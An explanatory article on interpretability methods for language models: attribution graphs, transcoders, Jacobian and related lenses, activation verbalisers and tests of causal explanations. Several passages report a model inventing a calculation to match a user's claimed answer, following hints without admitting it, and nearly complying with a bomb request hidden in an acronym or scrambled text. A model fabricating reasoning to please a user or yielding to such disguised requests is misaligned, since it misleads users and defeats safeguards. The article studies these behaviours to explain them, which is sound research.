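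When the researchers suppressed both words at the line break and activated a "green" feature instead, the probability of the final word changed. The same edit at any other token had no effect. In 25 other poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, often by writing a different sentence. These results support both conditions that Hanna and Ameisen later set for planning, that the model represents a word before producing it and that the representation affects whether the word appears. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the rest, or the model may not have planned ahead in those poems.

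In the graph for 36 + 59, one path approximates the sum and activates a feature for sums near 92. In a parallel path for the last digit, a "6 + 9" feature, which works like an entry in an addition table, activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they favor 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92 (6 and 6 make 12), but the model answered 91, so the explanation isn't exact.

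When asked, Claude described the schoolbook method. Only the "6 + 9" step of that method resembles the graph, which contains an approximate sum where Claude's account has a carried digit. To check that the difference was not just an effect of asking the question in a different format, the researchers traced the answer again in the conversation where Claude gave its explanation, and found the same features.

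The "6 + 9" feature was also active in text that wasn't an arithmetic problem. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 should date from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is probably the best evidence that the feature performs addition and doesn't merely recognise arithmetic exercises.

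### Longer answers and less tidy problems

Some of the other cases are closer to decisions that people might need explained. One prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which the prompt didn't name. Suppressing these features changed the model's top suggestion to loss of appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, the other candidate diagnosis in the graph. But this was a textbook case, and the researchers found that harder ones involved many parallel rules of thumb, some of them clinically doubtful.

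Another prompt asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute on its own, and included a user's claim that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote out a plausible calculation that ended with 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the claimed answer. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the invented cosine changed too. For the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, a false hint didn't change the final answer. The graph could not show why the model used the hint, because that depended on attention.

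### How much a graph captures

Two scores measure how much of the computation goes through features. Completeness is the share of the input to influential nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The stricter replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. If every node gets 20% of its input from error terms, completeness is 0.8, but after three steps only 0.8³ = 51% of the influence can be traced to the prompt.

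Ameisen and colleagues give replacement and completeness scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer version 0.37, although their completeness scores were almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). Path length probably explains most of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores.

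These scores are for full graphs. Pruning lowers them because everything it removes counts as error. The table shows the drop for a graph of the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 55 nodes, but reducing the graph to that size loses nearly a third of the inputs. The simplified diagrams in the case studies leave out still more. The researchers deliberately did not score these diagrams because they omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as "this is a math problem".

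Even high scores would not show that the original model works in the same way. To check this on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers the models diverged considerably, especially in the size of the effects, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. A single edge is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of them. The experiments on Haiku succeeded partly because they tested a weaker claim, typically that a strong push on a whole group of features would move the answer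 in the expected direction.

Lindsey and colleagues, who knew the tool very well, informally estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts. When the method worked, they could often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

### Replications on open models

In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint report on circuit tracing. By then several groups had written their own versions of the method, and people had generated over 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. The open-source versions covered small models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They reproduced many of the original findings, though the graphs had some uninterpretable nodes and missing pieces, and the behaviours they uncovered were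 often less interesting than those in Haiku. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) later applied the method to models that take both pictures and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applied it to an image generator.

The joint report confirms that cross-layer transcoders generally do better than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. It also shows that the scores can conflict. In GPT-2, the researchers trained per-layer transcoders further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's. The mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that the match between predictions matters more, because a replacement model should explain behaviour without error terms.

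The number of active features also affects the comparison. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score because it used more features per token (452, compared with 360 for another design), which gave the graph more paths.

The joint report also makes a more basic criticism of the addition case. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, whereas the graphs show lookup tables. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the right outputs, not to preserve the geometry of the model's representations, so it may break a smooth curve into many separate features. The "6 + 9" feature can affect the answer exactly as described and still be a fragment of a more general method.

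The same report describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" because each one shows how a model added two particular numbers, not how it adds in general. Virtual weights could in principle show the general method, since the part that doesn't pass through attention is the same for every prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found those weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so many large weights connect features that are never active together and therefore have no effect. Restricting the analysis to features that are active on addition problems made most of the connections understandable, but few domains have such clear boundaries.

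### Where the graphs fail

The most common failure involves attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a text that mentioned visits to Aunt Sally and later broke off after a second "Aunt". Claude continued it with "Sally". In the graph, features for the earlier "Sally" promote the answer directly, which is correct but unhelpful because it doesn't explain how the model picked out that word. The model presumably searched for what had followed "Aunt" before, but it did so in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

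A graph of a model's decision can leave out how the model arrived at the correct answer. Claude was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and answered "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Someone using such a graph to audit an exam-style decision would learn only which letter the model copied.

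Error terms cause a different failure. A user scrambled many of the letters in a request for a program to steal passwords, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how Claude had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data had contained little such text. This is a serious limitation for safety work, since people who try to get around a model's training often use unusual text.

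Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations. These features made it decline to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented name, plays. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude says "basketball". A graph of that answer would not normally include the suppressed features, because they are off or weak. The researchers found them only by comparing the two prompts. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport.

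Missing refusals are hard to explain for the same reason. In one test, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and started to comply before refusing. As in the acronym example, separate paths had supplied the letters, and no feature for the whole word had been active beforehand. That explains why the model didn't refuse at once, but not why it carried on after writing the word. The graphs for the next few tokens showed only copying and grammar. The researchers guessed that the model had failed to connect the word with the request to make something. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, at ten times the strength it reached later in the response, the model could refuse immediately, but only if they let the attention patterns change.

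### Bringing attention into the graph

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a partial repair. Before the final normalisation, the score that determines how much one token attends to another is a product of their two residual vectors with a fixed matrix in between. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

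$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $q$ is the token that attends, $k$ is the one it attends to, $i$ runs over the features active at $q$, and $j$ over those at $k$. With 100 active features at each token, every head has 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size.

Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is impractical to calculate between distant layers because there are too many routes. In a model with 16 heads per layer, a vector can go through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 17¹⁰, or about two trillion, routes across ten layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. However, edges through the MLP blocks are then no longer exact and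 may hold only for the prompt being traced.

The new graphs explain much of what the old ones missed. In the Aunt Sally example, an earlier head marks "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". Later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' inputs, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts. They had to edit 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits.

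Tracing the answer to the multiple-choice question led to attention heads that respond to "correct answer" features, which were active on the text of option B. These features depend partly on features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes blocked the trace before it reached the underlying fact.

When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads respond if the colour and the fruit match, and others respond if they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but it didn't seem to do so.

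This analysis still doesn't fully explain an attention pattern, because a head divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens. A token may receive more attention because something lowered the other tokens' scores, and researchers have to look for such effects by hand.

A more ambitious approach also replaces the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits attention into many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. The theory is that ordinary attention heads mix several functions, as polysemantic neurons do. In February 2026 the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined these units with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including a new version of the Dallas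 example in which attention units appear as nodes alongside the features.

Researchers can also retrain the model so that its attention heads attend to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, in a version of GPT-2 trained this way, explaining 90% of an average edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. The graphs describe the retrained model, which may not reach its answers the same way as the original.

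## Can a model's activations be translated directly into words?

An attribution graph requires a trained dictionary and a person to label and group its features. A lens, such as the one Zahedi and colleagues used to find the word "Texas" at the token "Dallas" in Gemma, takes much less work. Other methods have a language model describe an activation in whole sentences. These descriptions can express more, but it is harder to rule out that the model is guessing.

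### Three lenses

A lens takes the model's last step, rescaling and then multiplication by the matrix $W_U$ of stored token vectors, and applies it to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer, usually after a correction:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The matrix $M_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are the correction for layer $\ell$.

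The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, translates a layer's activations into words as if they came from the final layer, without correcting for differences between layers. It works well in late layers because every layer adds its output to the same stream of activations. In earlier layers, a direction may represent something different from what it represents in the final layer, and the top-ranked words are often meaningless fragments.

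The tuned lens trains $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that its predictions match the model's final output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that it predicted their outputs better than the logit lens did. However, a lens can predict the model's answer well without showing the steps that lead to it.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July. It measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model writes, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of such effects: each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the activation changes. The lens uses the average

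$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\; t,\; s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

as its $M_\ell$, with $b_\ell = 0$. Here $z_s$ is the final vector at position $s$. The average covers every token position $t$, every position $s$ from there to the end of the text, and 1,000 prompts $p$ of 128 tokens each.

Averaging over prompts matters because an activation's effect on a single prompt depends both on what the activation represents and on how the model uses it there. For example, strengthening a "spider" direction by one unit might change three logits as follows (the numbers are invented).

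| The prompt asks for | "spider" | "8" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the animal's name | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| the number of legs | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| what the animal spins | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| a description of the animal | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

From the leg question alone, the lens would translate the direction as "8". The average gives "spider".

Looking at later positions helps too. At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", a model may already have recalled "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, reports that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

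Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model needs an intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the word most often on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens came last. On a prompt about the colour of Mars that didn't name the planet, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens produced fragments until 58% of the way through the network, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is acceptable in a tool meant to show intermediate steps.

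It isn't obvious why the J-lens and the tuned lens differ so much, since both replace the rest of the network with a linear map. The review suggests that the tuned lens learns which outputs usually accompany an activation, including those that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off new computation. That can't be the whole explanation, though. A result called Stein's lemma says that if an activation $x$ has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and an output $g$ depends only on $x$, then

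$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)]$$

The left side is an average gradient, as in the J-lens, and the right side is the slope of the best linear fit. Under these conditions, both methods would give the same map for the same target. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a related argument to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and analyses how far real networks depart from it. The J-lens's advantage must therefore come from these departures or from its different target, which includes later positions.

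### Swapping one word for another

Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that on average promotes that token. Researchers can use these vectors to edit an activation as well as to read it. To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each vector the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h$$

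where $V$ holds the two vectors, $V^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, $c$ holds the two amounts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it ends up with 0.5 and 3. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for another word in the activations changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping in a random word from the same category produced the answer matching the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

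The "spider" vector might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers' vectors too. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". The results for arithmetic were similar. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. In patching experiments, the same layers mattered for each step.

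The researchers then asked how much of a concept's effect comes from the directions the lens can read. They built a separate direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each direction into a J-space component, a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance. The table shows the results of swaps on 90 two-step questions.

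| What the researchers swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space component held fixed | 6% |

A small part of the direction produced most of its effect, and much of the remaining effect also went through the J-space. About 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time in the middle layers. They explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

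A model can also use the same vector for several tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This was one of the better cases. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when its strength was doubled. It failed mostly where the original word was only weakly present in the activation, as number words often were.

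### What survives without these directions

A model isn't necessarily using every concept that is visible through the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and, in the model's activations, swapped the name of each passage's language for another. In a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The word "Spanish" was about equally visible in all of these tasks.

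A lens can miss information that the model is using. When the model had to continue a text with lines of a certain width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, the number did appear, and swapping it for another number changed the model's answer.

A broader test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. It kept the vectors for words that Sonnet 4.5 was about to say, so that the ablation would target the model's reasoning and not its output. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the strongest version of the ablation. Next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and the model stayed fluent. It also did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice exam questions and finding answers in a passage. But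 it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, summarisation and writing sonnets.

The researchers describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but they can't predict which kind a new task will use. Performance fell on free-form trivia questions but not on multiple-choice ones, although both test factual knowledge. It fell less on maths problems when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. The researchers compare the arrangement to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

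J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that most directly promote words, so it's unsurprising that they control what a model reports. Their role in intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out is stronger evidence. The reviewer considers a simpler explanation, that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness and the model adds "capital city" to it. Swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer differ in timing, which counts against this explanation. But in the reviewer's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word on some prompts. The reviewer still found the evidence for stored intermediate steps convincing, especially in poetry, where swapping a planned rhyme also changed the word before it ("coming fight" became "morning light").

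### Limits and repairs

The J-lens takes little enough data and computing for outside groups to test. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses, and the reviewer's team built one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight high-end graphics chips. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is very small, and nobody yet knows whether the same structure exists in models of that size.

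The lens's most basic limitation is that it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", if at all. The available concepts also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as 什么意思 ("what does it mean"), while an English-language vocabulary might have no token for the same concept. The reviewer's team noticed that these Chinese tokens appear when a sentence is ambiguous, for example at the end of a line that might be prose or verse. Suppressing them made the model worse at inferring the context, though the team calls this finding preliminary.

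A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might come from a question about spiders or from the thought that a particular spider has lost some legs. Some lists make no sense, particularly in the first third of the network. Either the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens can't decode them.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. Small errors can build up as the calculation works backwards through many layers. The R-lens limits this by treating some nonlinear parts, such as the divisors in the rescaling steps, as constants. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, ablating the R-lens directions reduced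 accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than ablating the J-lens directions did, which means the earlier readouts are not just associations in the lens. Readouts did not improve in the smallest models.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It builds on this repair and also addresses the very noisy Jacobians that some token positions produce, which spoil the average. The method sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard the clusters that give bad readouts. A final filter removes words that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it is as easy to use as the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or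 the R-lens, but ask readers to treat the update as preliminary.

Longer words need a different method, such as Gurnee and colleagues' template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete but that didn't contain it. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages to get a direction for the word. This lens could read "photosynthesis", and swapping the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

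### From word lists to sentences

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses a model to translate its own activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with the one to be explained. Since the prompt establishes a pattern of repetition, the model should continue with whatever the activation represents. Researchers can also use other prompts to test for specific information, such as by inserting the activation for "United Kingdom" into a question about a country's largest city and checking whether the model outputs "London".

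Models don't normally receive activations from another text in this way, so the translation may lose or distort information. LatentQA addresses this by training a model, the verbaliser, to answer questions about activations. To make a training example, the researchers instruct the target model, for example, to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and store an activation from the end of the instruction. They pair this activation with a question about how the assistant will respond and an answer that mentions self-assured victory. After training on many such examples, the verbaliser should be able to answer questions about activations from text it hasn't seen.

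A verbaliser may just memorise which answers go with which activations if its training data has too little variety. *Activation Oracles* therefore trains verbalisers on more varied data and tests them on tasks very different from the ones they were trained on.

Natural language autoencoders don't need question-and-answer pairs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbaliser $A$ turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation:

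$$h \;\rightarrow\; A(h) = \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; R(\text{text}) = \hat{h} \approx h$$

The idea is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, except that a written description replaces the list of active features. Reconstruction quality is an automatic test of the description, because the reconstructor cannot recover $h$ from a description that leaves out too much.

But accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. The two models learn together, so they can develop their own conventions. If the verbaliser mentions a storm whenever a certain direction is strong, the reconstructor can learn to restore that direction from the word "storm", even if the target model isn't representing anything about weather.

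Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with a method they call an oracle lens. They first trained the reconstructor to turn phrases into template directions, then froze it while training the verbaliser. The verbaliser proposes several phrases, and the method searches for the combination of their directions that best matches the activation. Given faulty code, the lens produced the phrase "TypeError: dictionary changed", which names the error the code would cause. The lens explained only 31% of the variance in the activations (after rescaling so that all directions counted equally), considerably less than natural language autoencoders do. The researchers suspect that its phrases contain fewer fabrications, but this remains to be tested.

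### Does the verbaliser read or guess?

A correct answer in the "London" test above doesn't show that the activation contained anything about London. If the activation conveys only "United Kingdom", the model can supply the country's largest city from what it learned in training. A trained verbaliser can do the same on a larger scale, by inferring roughly what text the target model was processing and answering from that text. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies have found such shortcuts to be severe and common in existing verbalisers.

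This matters most when someone wants to explain a decision. If a verbaliser detects that an activation came from a loan application with a low income, it can generate a plausible reason for the refusal without any information about how the model reached it, and a person who had read only the form could give much the same explanation.

One can test whether a verbaliser is reading activations or guessing by using facts that only the target model has learned. A verbaliser that reads activations should still be able to report these facts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that verbalisers may need training on the same data as the model they inspect, as one would expect if they were relying on their own knowledge.

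Researchers can also give a second model the prompt without the activations and see whether it answers just as well. Lenses need a similar baseline, since a list of topical words may add little to the text itself. A reader who commented on the review tested a J-lens on a model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies, a smaller lead than the margin the commenter had set in advance. One advantage of the lens over the commenter's trained verbalisers was that it kept a weak signal (0.620) when the model's written reasoning was missing, while the verbalisers gave the same output every time.

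An intervention gives better evidence than any of these comparisons, because it can show that the model uses what the description names. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports descriptions of Claude planning possible rhymes for a couplet. The verbaliser could have guessed these from knowing how couplets work. But Lindsey and colleagues had already changed the end of a line by suppressing features for the planned words, and swapping J-lens vectors for planned rhymes had a similar effect. To test a new description without such support, researchers would have to find a direction for the concept it mentions, change the activations along that direction, and check that the model's answer changes accordingly.

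## How can a mechanistic explanation be shown to be wrong?

When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California", the model answered "Sacramento", as their explanation predicted. A different answer could have refuted the explanation, but a rival explanation might also have predicted "Sacramento". A good test is one for which rival explanations predict different results, but several popular tests are easy to pass.

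### Four standards

Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit for faithfulness (it works with everything else ablated), completeness (removing a part has the same effect in the circuit as in the full model) and minimality (every part matters in some situation). A fourth standard is that the explanation should correctly predict the results of interventions not used to find it.

Suppose a model has three parts, A, B and C. A and B each have an activation of 1, C does nothing, and the output is A + B, capped at 1. The intact model outputs 1.

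| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Circuit without A | Full model without A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Faithful and minimal, but incomplete |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | Faithful and complete, but not minimal |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes all three |

Even the third circuit can be explained wrongly. A researcher might think that the output is the larger of A and B, which gives the right answer for every on/off combination of the two. But under this explanation, halving both activations should give 0.5, and the model still outputs 1.

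Causal scrubbing derives testable predictions from a claim about what a part of the network represents. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers replace an activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then check whether the behaviour stays the same. For example, if an attention head signals only where a repeated name first appeared, replacing its activation with one from a sentence that has different names in the same positions should not change the behaviour.

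### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Each produces different intermediate results, so one might expect to be able to tell which one a network uses.

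The researchers first ran every possible sub-network by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these sub-networks so that the gates agreed with the neurons' activations. There were about 536 ways to do this per sub-network on average, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate values under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

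As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but no network had only one explanation.

The 85 circuits passed a lenient test, which only required a sub-network to give the right answers by itself, so many of them might fail a test of completeness. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they held under interventions. It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, whose neurons have to do far more than compute XOR. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

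Whether it matters that different explanations fit equally well depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to control a model may likewise accept any explanation that predicts the effects of changes. But if the explanations disagree about whether the model took a particular intermediate step, they won't satisfy an auditor who needs to know whether it did.

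### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is the theory behind searching for the neurons that implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language that should keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding results.

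Another indirect-object prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Changing this variable changes the algorithm's answer to "Kristi". To test whether a network works the same way, researchers take the activations that supposedly hold the variable from a sentence that repeats the first name, and copy them into the network's run on the original prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm with its variable changed.

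The difficulty is finding the right activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation vector and treats a few of the rotated coordinates as the variable. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the map doesn't have to be linear.

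They prove that some map will match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

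Roughly, the second assumption means that a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and look up what the algorithm would do. The third means that there is always an activation that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear maps on open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps achieved 100% interchange accuracy on the name task even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The researchers measured this accuracy on examples they had kept out of training, so testing on new examples of the same kind doesn't expose the problem. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

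Restricting the search to linear maps therefore makes the test much more informative, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly, and a linear search could miss those. With any kind of map, researchers can repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits that copy too, its fit to the trained network is not evidence that the trained network uses it.

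### Patches that open a dormant path

Linear searches can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The input reaches the output through $h_3$. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

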